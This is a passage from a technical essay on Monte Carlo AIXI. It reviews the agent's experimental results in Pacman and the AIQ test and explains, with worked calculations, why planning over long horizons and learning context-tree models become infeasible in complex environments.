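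ρUCT was never worse, but it made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. In the original Tiger, an agent can play well by considering only the next reward. Opening a door is worth −45 on average before the agent has listened, −6.5 after one report, and 6.7 after two reports that agree. Listening always costs 1, so the agent listens until opening a door is the better choice.

This doesn't work in Extended Tiger, because standing up leads to a reward only if the agent then opens the right door. A planner that simulates random moves afterwards is as likely to open the wrong one, so standing up looks dangerous. The simple planner's score of −0.97 is close to the −1 per cycle that an agent would get by only listening.

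Veness and colleagues attribute the similar results to their "modest set of test domains", where an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. Even in the 4×4 Grid, which had the longest horizon, the search tree did not measurably improve results. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the agent can learn small environments than that it can plan.

### Pacman

The Pacman experiment was meant to test how the agent scales. The agent moves through a 17 × 17 maze, eats food pellets and avoids four ghosts. At the start of each episode, every empty square has a 50% chance of containing a pellet. The ghosts wander at random until they come within five steps of the agent, and then chase it for a short time. An episode ends when a ghost catches the agent or no food is left.

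The agent sees neither the whole maze nor the exact positions of the ghosts. Its 16 observation bits contain the following:

- Four bits show whether there is a wall on each side of its square.
- Four bits show whether a ghost is in its direct line of sight in each direction.
- Four bits do the same for food.
- Three bits show whether it can smell food within two, three or four steps.
- One bit shows whether it is under the effect of a power pill.

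The agent loses 1 point for each move, 10 for running into a wall, and 50 for being caught. It gains 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. If several of these happen at once, the rewards and penalties are added together.

The game has about 10<sup>60</sup> distinct states, so planning would be hard even for an agent that knew the rules. Monte Carlo AIXI planned only four cycles ahead. Its memory was a 96-bit context, which covers less than four cycles because one action and one percept together take up 26 bits.

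During learning, more than half of the agent's moves were random until about cycle 69,000. Veness and colleagues stopped learning at several points and evaluated the model over 5,000 cycles without exploration, using different numbers of simulations. The average reward rose with more experience and with more search. With 500 simulations, the average reward was higher in these evaluations than during learning, when random moves and earlier mistakes lowered it.

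The trained agent learned not to run into walls, to look for food and to run away from ghosts. It did not chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which Veness and colleagues describe as the main thing it had yet to learn. But they list no reward for catching a ghost, so the agent may have had little reason to learn this.

The agent also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food nearby and no ghost in sight. A likely cause is its short horizon. If nothing of interest lies within four moves, every plan that avoids the walls loses 4 points, so the agent has no reason to prefer walking on to turning back.

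Veness and colleagues were optimistic that the agent could scale with more computing power, and its steady improvement supports this over the range they tested. But nobody knows the best possible score in this version of the game, and they gave no scores for other agents or human players, so the results don't show how much room for improvement remained.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient test

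In all these experiments, the agent's designers chose the domains and tuned its settings for each one. A broader test came from Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, who evaluated agents in large numbers of randomly generated environments. Their starting point was a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

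Here V is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, E is the set of computable environments with bounded total reward, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count for more. The sum is incomputable for much the same reasons as AIXI.

The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test replaces the sum with a random sample of programs. If a computer generates programs bit by bit at random, short ones come up more often, in line with the weights that AIXI gives them, so the test can take a plain average of the agent's scores.

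Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands, and added a ninth command that produces random symbols. In the default version, each memory cell holds one of five symbols, and rewards range from −100 to 100. They ran every program twice, the second time with the sign of each reward reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

Legg and Veness compared Monte Carlo AIXI with four simpler agents. Freq picks the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores all observations. The others use versions of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation. Monte Carlo AIXI had the highest score in episodes of 100,000 cycles. It lost this advantage in shorter episodes, and attempts to modify it to do well in both failed. They concluded that its complex world model is slow to learn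 but ultimately the most powerful.

Further experiments varied the agent's search effort and context depth in episodes of 50,000 cycles. The score rose consistently as simulations per action increased from 5 to 100. Increasing the context depth beyond 8 bits seemed to bring no further gain, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure. Greater depths might help only in longer episodes, because the agent has more contexts to learn about in a deeper tree.

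The test suggests that more search makes the agent better, but only over a small range of search budgets. Even the largest was 1/250 of what the agent needed in Tiger. The environments were also simple. Almost 40% of the randomly generated programs had at most ten commands. The test wasn't fully independent either, because Joel Veness was the lead designer of Monte Carlo AIXI, and AIXI is by definition the best agent under the measure that AIQ approximates.

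### Attempts to repeat the results

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Ondřej Vadinský (2016) repeated the AIQ experiments with newly generated programs and found the same ranking of agents in the default test, judged by each agent's best score. The simpler agents scored within about 1.5 points of their original results, but Monte Carlo AIXI's scores differed more. Its best score was 3.5 points higher than the original in episodes of 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower in episodes of 100,000, with margins of error of about 1.8 points. The original settings were not known, which may explain the difference.

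Vadinský also tried 840 combinations of settings for Monte Carlo AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the average score was 39.8 with a horizon of one cycle and 49.5 with horizons of two to five. Whether the horizon was longer than one cycle accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. Looking ahead helped more clearly here than in the rollout comparison, but a one-cycle horizon is a more severe restriction than one-step rollouts, which still count later rewards.

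Adding context beyond a depth of 8 did not help in the same way. Among agents with a horizon of at least two cycles whose exploration decreased over time, those with a context depth of 8 averaged 51.9, compared with 50.0 for depths of 16 and 32. This fits the earlier finding that the benefit of more context levels off at around 8 bits.

The experiments with more possible actions are the most relevant to scaling. Legg and Veness had reported that changing the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 or 20 made no qualitative difference, apart from slower learning. Vadinský found that scores fell as the number of actions grew, for every agent except Freq, and that Monte Carlo AIXI was especially affected. Larger observations also affected Monte Carlo AIXI somewhat, but had little effect on the other agents. He cautioned that part of the fall could come from the agents' settings, which may have been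 tuned too closely to the five-symbol version.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), the published version of the study, again found that the simpler agents' results matched the original results well, while Monte Carlo AIXI's differed. It also suggested that the test may not be complex enough, because the differences between agents were small.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, used Monte Carlo AIXI as a baseline for a new agent, AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting to predict the total reward that will follow each action and so needs no search. They ran both agents eight times in three of the original domains (Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 Grid). AIQI-CTW earned more reward than Monte Carlo AIXI in all three after equal amounts of computing time.

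In this comparison, Monte Carlo AIXI had much less experience and computation than it had needed for near-optimal play in the original experiments. It ran for 10,000 cycles in each domain, which is 1/500 of what it had needed in Kuhn Poker. In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors it used 200 simulations per action instead of 5,000, and in the 4×4 Grid it used 40 instead of 500. AIQI-CTW could run for 100,000 cycles because it chooses actions much faster.

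Kim and Lee acknowledge that Monte Carlo AIXI can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. Their results are therefore consistent with the original ones, but show how poorly the agent competes with little computation. They shortened its runs, and reduced its search in the 4×4 Grid, to keep the running time manageable, even though these domains are among the smallest that Veness and colleagues had used 15 years earlier.

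## Why does the cost of planning rise so fast with the horizon?

Each extra cycle multiplies the number of possible futures, and random sampling avoids only part of the extra work. In principle, AIXI should look ahead to the end of its life, but Veness and colleagues considered this infeasible for their agent, "even using Monte-Carlo approximation". The longest horizon in the original experiments was 12 cycles.

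### Counting the futures

With a horizon of one cycle, an exact planner has to consider each action and, for each action, every percept that could follow. With |𝒜| actions and |𝒳| percepts, there are |𝒜| × |𝒳| possible futures. With a horizon of two cycles, the planner has to repeat the whole calculation after each of these, because the best second action may depend on the first percept. A horizon of m cycles therefore gives

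$$(|\mathcal A|\cdot|\mathcal X|)^m$$

futures, and exact expectimax takes time of the same order.

In Pacman, an action and a percept together take 26 bits, so each cycle has 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million) possible codes. Over four cycles, there are 2<sup>104</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>, possible sequences of codes. A computer that examined a billion of these sequences per second would need more than 600 trillion years for one decision. Adding a fifth cycle would multiply that time by 67 million.

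This is an upper bound, because most of the codes never occur. The 8 reward bits can encode 256 rewards, but the rules produce only a few different totals. The three bits for the smell of food can take only four of their eight combinations, because food within two steps is also within three and four.

In TicTacToe, the gap is even larger. Each cycle takes 25 bits, and the agent makes at most five moves in a legal game, which gives 2<sup>125</sup> (about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup>) sequences of codes. But the players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders.

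However, the agent doesn't start with these rules. Its KT estimates never reach zero, so its learned model always gives the impossible codes some small probability. An exact calculation would have to include all of these codes, but an approximate one can ignore them.

Small percepts keep the number of possible futures manageable only when the horizon is short. Kuhn Poker, with 8 bits per cycle and a horizon of two, has 65,536 futures, which a computer could easily go through. The 4×4 Grid has only 4 bits per cycle, but with a horizon of 12 it has 2<sup>48</sup> futures, or about 280 trillion.

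Planning would take far less computation if the agent could recognize when two histories lead to the same situation. If it knew the rules of the 4×4 Grid and could see its position, it could work out the value of each of the 16 squares with one cycle left, use those values to work out the values with two cycles left, and so on. According to the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), each step of this method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the Grid, this is 4 × 16² = 1,024 per cycle, or about 12,000 for the whole horizon.

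Monte Carlo AIXI cannot do this because it treats every history as a separate situation. In Pacman, the method would be impractical even for an agent that could see the full game state, because the game has about 10<sup>60</sup> states.

### What random sampling saves

A planner that samples percepts doesn't need to consider every possible one. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved how much computation this can save. A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. They assumed the planner has a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state.

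From the current state, their algorithm tries each of the k actions C times. It does the same from every state it reaches, until it has looked H steps ahead. Working back from the end, it then averages over the C samples for each action and picks the action with the highest average. The running time is of order

$$(kC)^H$$

and does not depend on the number of states at all. The planner only needs the average value of the possible next states, and the accuracy of an average depends on the size of the sample. If the values lie between 0 and 1, the average of 100 samples typically has an error of 0.05 or less, whether there are ten possible next states or 16 million.

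The horizon is still in the exponent. Kearns and colleagues worked with discounted rewards, where each further step multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ below 1. For an agent whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible, they set

$$H=\left\lceil\log_\gamma\frac{\lambda}{V_{\max}}\right\rceil,\qquad C=\frac{V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(2H\log\frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}+\log\frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda}\right)$$

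where R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward, V<sub>max</sub> = R<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total, and λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4. Suppose there are four actions, rewards are at most 1, each step halves the value of a reward, and ε is 0.1. The planner then has to look only nine steps ahead, but C is about 28 million. The tree has about 3 × 10<sup>72</sup> branches. These settings are sufficient, and a planner may do well with far fewer samples, but the guarantee is of no practical use.

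Kearns and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce the work. The first is to take fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors less important. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root, which in this example still leaves more than 10<sup>36</sup> branches. The second is to merge branches at the same level that reach the same state. If only N<sub>0</sub> states are reachable, the tree then has at most about N<sub>0</sub> × H nodes. ρUCT cannot merge branches this way because its nodes represent histories rather than states.

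They also proved that no planner can avoid the exponential growth in general if it can only draw samples from a simulator. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of H steps, and only one randomly chosen endpoint of the resulting tree has a reward. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to try endpoints until it finds the reward, which takes on the order of 2<sup>H</sup> calls to the simulator. On average, it has to try about half a million endpoints for H = 20 and more than 500 trillion for H = 50.

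The theorem applies to ρUCT, which uses its learned model only to draw samples. FAC-CTW also computes explicit probabilities, so the theorem doesn't rule out a faster planner that uses them. But complexity theory gives good reason not to expect such a planner to be fast in every environment.

ρUCT takes less work than sparse sampling because it concentrates on promising actions instead of trying them all equally often. But if many percepts are equally likely, almost every simulation produces a new one. With four actions and 500 simulations, the tree then has about 125 branches per action, each visited only once. It never grows far beyond the first cycle, so random rollouts simulate the rest of the horizon. Veness and colleagues expect ρUCT to perform about as well as one-step rollouts in such environments.

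### One simulation and many

Veness and colleagues also write that larger values of D and m come "at the expense of linearly increasing computation time". This is the time for a single simulation, so it doesn't contradict the exponential growth in the number of simulations needed.

That number depends on the effective branching factor, b, which is the number of distinct continuations per cycle that the search has to examine. Suppose there are four actions and each has two likely percepts, so b = 8. In Extended Tiger, the agent ran 25,000 simulations of four cycles in 12.6 seconds, or about half a millisecond each. At that speed, the figures are as follows:

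| Horizon | Time for one simulation | Number of futures (8<sup>m</sup>) | Time to sample each future once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cycles | 0.5 ms | 4,096 | 2 seconds |
| 20 cycles | 2.5 ms | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 90 million years |
| 50 cycles | 6.3 ms | 1.4 × 10<sup>45</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> years |

The second column rises linearly, as Veness and colleagues wrote, but the last two rise exponentially.

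A good search can drop bad actions early, so it doesn't have to sample every future. But even if it only had to examine two continuations per cycle, each decision would take about 45 minutes with a horizon of 20 and more than 200,000 years with a horizon of 50.

A theorem by Rémi Munos, restated in *EGG-SR* (2025), makes the role of the branching factor precise for a related method called optimistic planning. After n simulations, the loss from choosing the wrong action shrinks roughly in proportion to

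$$n^{-\log(1/\gamma)/\log\kappa}$$

where κ is the branching factor among near-optimal plans only. With a discount factor of 0.9, halving the loss takes about 870,000 times as many simulations if κ = 8, about 96 times as many if κ = 2, and less than twice as many if κ = 1.1. The total number of actions and percepts therefore matters less than how many plans look almost as good as the best one.

### Trees that mislead the search

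In some environments, UCT can do far worse than exhaustive search. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed this with a tree in which the best path looks worse with every step until the end. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected the proof.

The agent can continue or stop at each of m steps. Stopping at step d gives a reward of 1 − d/m, and continuing at every step gives 1. With m = 20, the agent gets 0.95 if it stops at the first step, 0.90 if it stops at the second, and 0 if it stops at the last.

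Until the search has found that reward, stopping always has a higher average than continuing, by at least 1/m. The search continues only when the exploration bonus makes up the difference. Let v<sub>d</sub> be the number of visits to the point reached after continuing d times. With UCT's usual bonus, the search can reach the final reward only if

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln v_{d-1}}{v_d}}\ge\frac1m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v_{d-1}\ge\exp\!\left(\frac{v_d}{2m^2}\right)$$

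This makes the number of visits grow exponentially with each step back towards the start. When m = 20, the search must choose to stop at least as often as it chooses to continue at every step, so each point gets at least twice as many visits as the next. By the time the search finds the reward, it must have visited the point after four steps at least 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, times.

The formula then requires at least e<sup>32,768/800</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>, visits to the point after three steps. The required number of visits to the point after two steps has more than 300 trillion digits, and getting back to the start of the tree takes two more exponentials. By comparison, an exhaustive search would have to try about a million paths.

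In general, the number of simulations is at least a tower of ⌊m − 3 log₂ m − 3⌋ exponentials. The tower contains no exponentials when m is below 16, so the result has no bearing on the horizons of up to 12 cycles that the agent used. It shows only that UCT is not guaranteed to perform well over longer horizons.

The proof also assumes that the search uses no random rollouts and breaks ties in favor of stopping, so its exact numbers don't apply to ρUCT. Orseau and Munos note that a planner could avoid the problem in this tree by never returning to an endpoint whose reward it already knows, but that this fails in an infinite tree without endpoints. ρUCT doesn't use this method.

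Coquelin and Munos call UCT "too optimistic". Its exploration bonus is meant to keep an action's score at least as high as its true value, but the average reward for continuing stays low as long as the search keeps choosing poor actions deeper in the tree. The bonus is too small to make up for this, so the search spends too little time on the branch it most needs to explore.

A larger bonus helps, but not enough. Coquelin and Munos also considered one that is the same, apart from constants, as the bonus that Shah and colleagues later used to repair UCT's convergence proof. According to the corrected formula of Orseau and Munos, the search then needs at least

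$$2^{2^{\lfloor m-2-4\log_2 m\rfloor}}$$

simulations to find the best reward. For m = 32, that is 2<sup>1,024</sup>, compared with about 4.3 billion paths for an exhaustive search.

Some of the figures quoted for this result are too high. Orseau and Munos give 2<sup>1,024</sup> for a depth of 25, but their formula gives only 2<sup>16</sup>, which is less than an exhaustive search would need. The original paper claimed more than 10<sup>156,837</sup> simulations for a depth of 20, but the corrected formula gives a trivial bound of 2. The growth is still doubly exponential, but it starts at greater depths than either paper's examples suggest.

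These lower bounds are compatible with the better convergence results for modified tree search. Shah and colleagues proved an error rate of 1/√n after n simulations, but this applies to a tree of fixed depth, and the constant factor can be enormous for a deep tree. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extends this work to environments with random transitions. These results are polynomial in the number of simulations or the required accuracy. None of them makes the computation polynomial in the horizon, which the hidden-reward example of Kearns and colleagues shows is impossible in general.

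Coquelin and Munos also proposed safer methods. In one, the bonus grows exponentially with the number of steps left, which makes it large enough to allow for poor choices further down the tree. The total reward lost during the search then grows exponentially with the depth instead of as a tower of exponentials. But the method is slow even in easy cases. If every path on the left gave a reward of 1 and every path on the right gave 0, it would still try both sides almost equally often for a time that grows exponentially with the depth.

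Another of their methods treats every complete path as a separate slot machine. This is also safe, but there are 2<sup>m</sup> machines to try. Their preferred algorithm, BAST, assumes that paths with the same beginning have similar rewards, so it can rule out a whole branch after a few samples. This works well if the assumption is true, but it is false in the misleading tree, where the best path shares its first 19 steps with one that gives no reward.

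### Rewards that random play does not find

Long horizons also make rollouts less informative. Suppose there are four actions and a reward requires ten particular moves in a row. A random rollout makes all ten with a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

With 500 simulations, the agent has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of finding the reward at least once. With 25,000, the chance is about 2.4%. The agent needs about 727,000 simulations for a 50% chance, and each extra move needed to reach the reward multiplies this number by four.

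The search tree doesn't help until the search has found the reward. Suppose the tree already covers every possible sequence of three moves. A rollout that starts from the right sequence needs only seven more correct random moves, which happens once in 16,384 attempts. But there are 64 such sequences, and without rewards to guide it, the search visits them about equally often. Only about one rollout in 64 starts from the right sequence, so the overall chance is again about 1 in 1,048,576.

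Even if the agent finds the reward in one simulation, it may still not choose the first action that led there. A single reward of 1,000 in 100,000 simulations raises that action's average by only 0.01. If the environment also has small, frequent rewards, random variation in them could easily hide this difference.

A reward is hard to find because the agent has to get every move right first, not because it comes late. Suppose instead that the agent gets one point at the end for each correct move it made before its first mistake. A random rollout then earns 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.33 points on average, after a correct first move and nothing after a wrong one. A few simulations are enough to identify the right first move, even though the reward is just as far away.

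### How hard planning is in general

A better algorithm than UCT might be able to plan far ahead with a reasonable amount of time and memory. Complexity theory addresses this possibility by classifying problems according to how much time or memory even the best algorithm needs. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most as some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. It is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It is in EXPTIME if an algorithm can solve it in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

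According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, planning takes polynomial time in the number of states and actions if the agent can see the state and the description lists every state. A long horizon changes this result if the description gives the horizon in binary. A horizon of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the usual method needs a million steps. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) proves that planning for a finite horizon written in binary is EXPTIME-complete. This makes little difference for a horizon of 50, because 50 steps take little time when the number of states is manageable.

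The bigger problem is that large environments have far too many states to list. They can still have short descriptions, since about 200 yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish 10<sup>60</sup> states, the number in Pacman. With such compact descriptions, planning is PSPACE-complete even without chance or observations.

Monte Carlo AIXI also has to deal with incomplete information. An environment in which the agent sees only part of the state is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) reports that solving one is PSPACE-complete. Memory is less of a problem than time because a program can work through an expectimax tree one path at a time, keeping only that path and a few running totals. The memory it needs then grows in proportion to the horizon, while the time grows exponentially.

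Exact methods for POMDPs often compute a plan for every belief the agent might hold about the hidden state. If the planner has to keep N alternative plans for the later steps, adding one more step can require up to |𝒜| · N<sup>|O|</sup> plans, where |O| is the number of possible observations. With four actions and two observations, a single plan can grow to 4 plans after one step, 64 after two, 16,384 after three, and more than a billion after four. Planning only from the agent's current history avoids this doubly exponential growth, because four steps have only 8<sup>4</sup> = 4,096 possible futures. In practice, algorithms can also discard plans that are never the best.

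| Planning problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Visible state, all states listed, short horizon | Polynomial time |
| Visible state, all states listed, horizon in binary | EXPTIME-complete |
| Partly hidden state, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| Partly hidden state, infinite horizon | Undecidable |

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) reports the last result, which means that no algorithm can solve every such problem, however long it runs. An agent with a fixed finite horizon avoids this limit.

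The environments that AIXI considers include every computable POMDP, so planning in all of them is at least as hard as planning in POMDPs. But these results don't prove that Monte Carlo AIXI needs more than polynomial time to plan well, because nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems do, although most computer scientists believe that they do. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proves that planning for several agents with separate observations cannot take polynomial time, and notes that there is no such proof for a single agent in a POMDP.

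More importantly, the classes describe the hardest problems of each kind. Some POMDPs are very hard to solve, but Pacman may not be one of them, and a good but imperfect plan may be easier to find. The results also apply to planners that have a correct description of the environment, while Monte Carlo AIXI plans with a model it has learned.

### Why many problems are easier

UCT became popular because it worked well in Go, a game with far more possible futures than any program can examine. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that the worst-case results for UCT "do not explain the success of UCT in practice" in such games, where a program has time for only a limited number of simulations. A theory of when planning is hard also has to explain why it can work well in games like Go.

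Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan proposed such a theory in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023). They computed complete tables of the states in 155 deterministic environments from popular benchmarks, including 67 based on Atari games. Some environments had tens of millions of states. The tables let them calculate the best action in every state exactly and compare the results with those of simpler strategies.

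One of these strategies is to pick the action that would have the highest average reward if all later moves were random. This was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. The one-step rollout planner approximates this strategy, so the result helps explain why that planner matched or almost matched ρUCT in seven of the eight small domains.

In the other environments, a planner may have to try every sequence of the next k actions before switching to random rollouts. If there are A actions and the planner needs at least n<sub>k</sub> rollouts per sequence to have an even chance of finding an optimal policy, the effective horizon is

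$$H=\min_k\big(k+\log_A n_k\big)$$

For example, with four actions, if one step of exhaustive planning with 64 rollouts per action is enough, the effective horizon is 1 + log₄ 64 = 4. If the planner has to try every sequence of three actions with 16 rollouts each, the effective horizon is 3 + log₄ 16 = 5. The planner chooses the number of exhaustive steps, k, that minimizes this total.

The number of time steps needed to find an optimal policy is T²A<sup>H</sup>, where T is the length of an episode. In the worst case, it is about T · A<sup>T</sup>/2. The number still grows exponentially with H, but H may be much smaller than the number of steps the agent has to look ahead.

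For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated an effective horizon of at most 10.2. This reduces the bound from about 10<sup>25</sup> time steps to about 180 million. Even the smaller bound was too high, since two standard deep-learning methods, PPO and DQN, needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

Across all the environments, the effective horizon predicted which ones were hard much better than the worst-case formula. For environments that PPO solved, the effective-horizon bound had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. The effective-horizon bound was typically off by a factor of 31, and the worst-case bound by a factor of 72 billion. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where planning that assumed random play was optimal, but in only 15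 of the other 51.

According to the theory, if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode, as the rollout calculation would suggest. But the effective horizon stays short when each correct move adds to the reward, even if the whole reward comes at the end.

These results weaken the argument that an agent cannot plan far ahead simply because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon. They are less reassuring for Monte Carlo AIXI because Laidlaw and colleagues studied deterministic environments, where an agent can learn a fixed sequence of actions and doesn't need a different plan for each possible percept. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to stochastic environments.

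The benchmarks may also be easier than most long-term tasks, since game designers usually give players frequent rewards that guide them toward the goal. Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of the environment's states, so an agent's designer cannot use it to predict whether a large new environment will be easy.

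## Why does the learned model fail in complex environments?

Even a perfect search would only find the best plan under the agent's learned model, and that model predicts well only in a narrow range of environments. Veness and colleagues list this as the first of the agent's two main limitations. They expect the agent to perform poorly if no suffix tree of bounded depth predicts the environment well. If such a tree exists but has to be large, they expect learning to take a prohibitive amount of experience. They consider it "unrealistic" to think the agent could cope with real images or sound. They give no calculations, but these expectations all follow from how the trees work.

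### Memory measured in bits

The context depth D counts bits rather than cycles, so the agent remembers fewer cycles when its percepts are larger. For the settings in the original experiments, the memory works out as follows:

| Domain | Bits per cycle | Context depth (D) | Cycles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Grid | 4 | 96 | 24 |
| 1d-maze | 3 | 32 | 10.7 |
| Cheese Maze | 11 | 96 | 8.7 |
| Tiger | 11 | 96 | 8.7 |
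| Extended Tiger | 13 | 96 | 7.4 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 6 | 32 | 5.3 |
| Kuhn Poker | 8 | 42 | 5.3 |
| Pacman | 26 | 96 | 3.7 |
| TicTacToe | 25 | 64 | 2.6 |

A short memory does no harm in TicTacToe, because each observation shows the whole board. In Pacman, the agent sees only its surroundings, so it would benefit from remembering more. When it predicts the first bit of a new percept, its 96 bits of context contain its latest action, three complete earlier cycles, and 16 of the 24 bits from the percept before those.

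A ghost that the agent last saw five moves ago therefore has no effect on its predictions. The agent also can't build a map of the maze. If two corridors have looked the same for the last few moves, the model treats them as the same place. The 100-point reward for clearing the maze is also hard to predict, because whether a pellet is the last one depends on everything the agent has eaten since the episode began. At best, the agent can learn how often the reward arrives when its surroundings look a certain way.

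A larger D would extend the memory and moderately increase computing time. The agent would need a context of 2,600 bits to cover 100 cycles of Pacman, and each simulation would take about 27 times as long. But a suffix tree cannot skip recent bits to reach an older one. To use an observation from ten cycles ago in Pacman, a tree would first have to branch on more than 200 bits that arrived since then, even if none of them mattered.

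### Each context needs its own data

Each leaf of a suffix tree keeps its own counts of zeros and ones, so what the agent learns at one leaf doesn't change the estimate at any other. Suppose the next bit is 1 whenever an odd number of the last 20 bits are 1. A programmer could write this rule in one line, but a suffix tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations. Shorter contexts don't help, because the next bit looks like a fair coin toss if even one of the 20 bits is missing. An agent that had learned the right answer for all but one of the combinations would still estimate about a 50% chance that the next bit is 1 when it saw the remaining combination.

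A shallow tree can partly learn some rules. If the next bit matched the majority of the last 20, a tree that used only the last five would do better than chance, though an accurate tree would still need many leaves.

The learning bound of Veness and colleagues shows the same dependence on the number of leaves. The general bound on an agent's prediction error has one term for the starting weight of the best model and one for how far that model's predictions diverge from the true environment. For a suffix tree with L leaves that has the right shape but still has to learn its probabilities, the second term after n cycles is at most

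$$L\,\gamma\!\left(\frac nL\right),\qquad \gamma(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z<1\\[2pt] \tfrac12\log_2 z+1 & \text{if } z\ge 1\end{cases}$$

for each bit of the percept. As long as there have been fewer cycles than there are leaves, this is simply n, or an average of 1 per cycle. Predicting every bit with a probability of 50% never gives an average squared error above 1/2, so the bound guarantees nothing during this time. Only later does the logarithm take over and the average error have to fall.

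The tree's low starting weight is a further obstacle. If D is greater than 20, a full tree with 2<sup>20</sup> leaves takes about 2.1 million bits to encode, so its starting weight is about 2<sup>−2.1 million</sup>. The agent's prior strongly favors much smaller trees. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Learning Universal Predictors* that a tree drawn at random from the CTW prior has D/2 + 1 leaves on average, which is 49 for D = 96. AIXI's prior gives this rule far more weight because a short program can express it.

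We can estimate how long the agent would take to learn the 20-bit rule. The full tree's code has about two bits per leaf, so the tree has to predict better than a coin toss by about two bits per leaf before it outweighs the simplest tree. If a leaf sees the same result four times, the product of its KT estimates is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac78\approx0.27$$

compared with 1/16 for four coin tosses. This is an advantage of about 2.1 bits, so the agent needs roughly four visits to each leaf. The following table assumes that all contexts are equally common and that a cycle takes 0.1 seconds, the shortest search time in the original experiments.

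| Bits that the rule depends on | Leaves | Cycles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 4,100 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 4.2 million | 5 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 4.3 billion | 14 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14,000 years |

With 40 bits, memory would run out long before the agent had learned the rule, because the workstation's 24 gigabytes would provide only about 0.02 bytes for each leaf.

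These figures apply to rules with no structure that a small tree could use, and many environments are easier. In Pacman, most combinations of bits never occur, and a tree needs leaves only for those that do. The agent also learned not to run into walls, which requires the tree's context to include only the latest action and a few bits of the previous observation.

Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has to learn a number of probabilities proportional to the number of distinct contexts. They argue that this hurts their agent much less than it hurts Active-LZ, the earlier agent based on data compression, for two reasons. Their agent favors small trees, so its predictions come mainly from trees with enough data to be reliable. It also finds the value of an action by searching, whereas Active-LZ has to learn a value for every context in addition to the probabilities.

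Both points help explain why the agent learned faster than Active-LZ. But the first only protects the agent from trusting estimates based on too little data. When a long context is new, the agent falls back on shorter ones, and if those lack the relevant information, it predicts poorly.

The separate counts probably also slowed the agent down in TicTacToe, where it needed 500,000 cycles to play well. Three in a row wins along the top of the board for the same reason as along the bottom, but the trees can't represent this, so they have to learn about the two rows separately. If a tree also branches on the contents of other squares, it has to learn about the same row again for each arrangement of those squares.

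### Images and sound

Large percepts increase the computation the trees require and slow their learning. A grayscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, a common size for programs that learn to play Atari games from the screen, takes up 84 × 84 × 8 = 56,448 bits at 8 bits per pixel. This is slightly less than the 2<sup>16</sup> bits per cycle in Hutter's example of an agent with a camera.

To remember just one earlier frame, the agent would need a context depth of at least 56,448. It updates about D nodes for each percept bit, so one imagined cycle would take

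$$56{,}448\times56{,}448\approx3.2\times10^9$$

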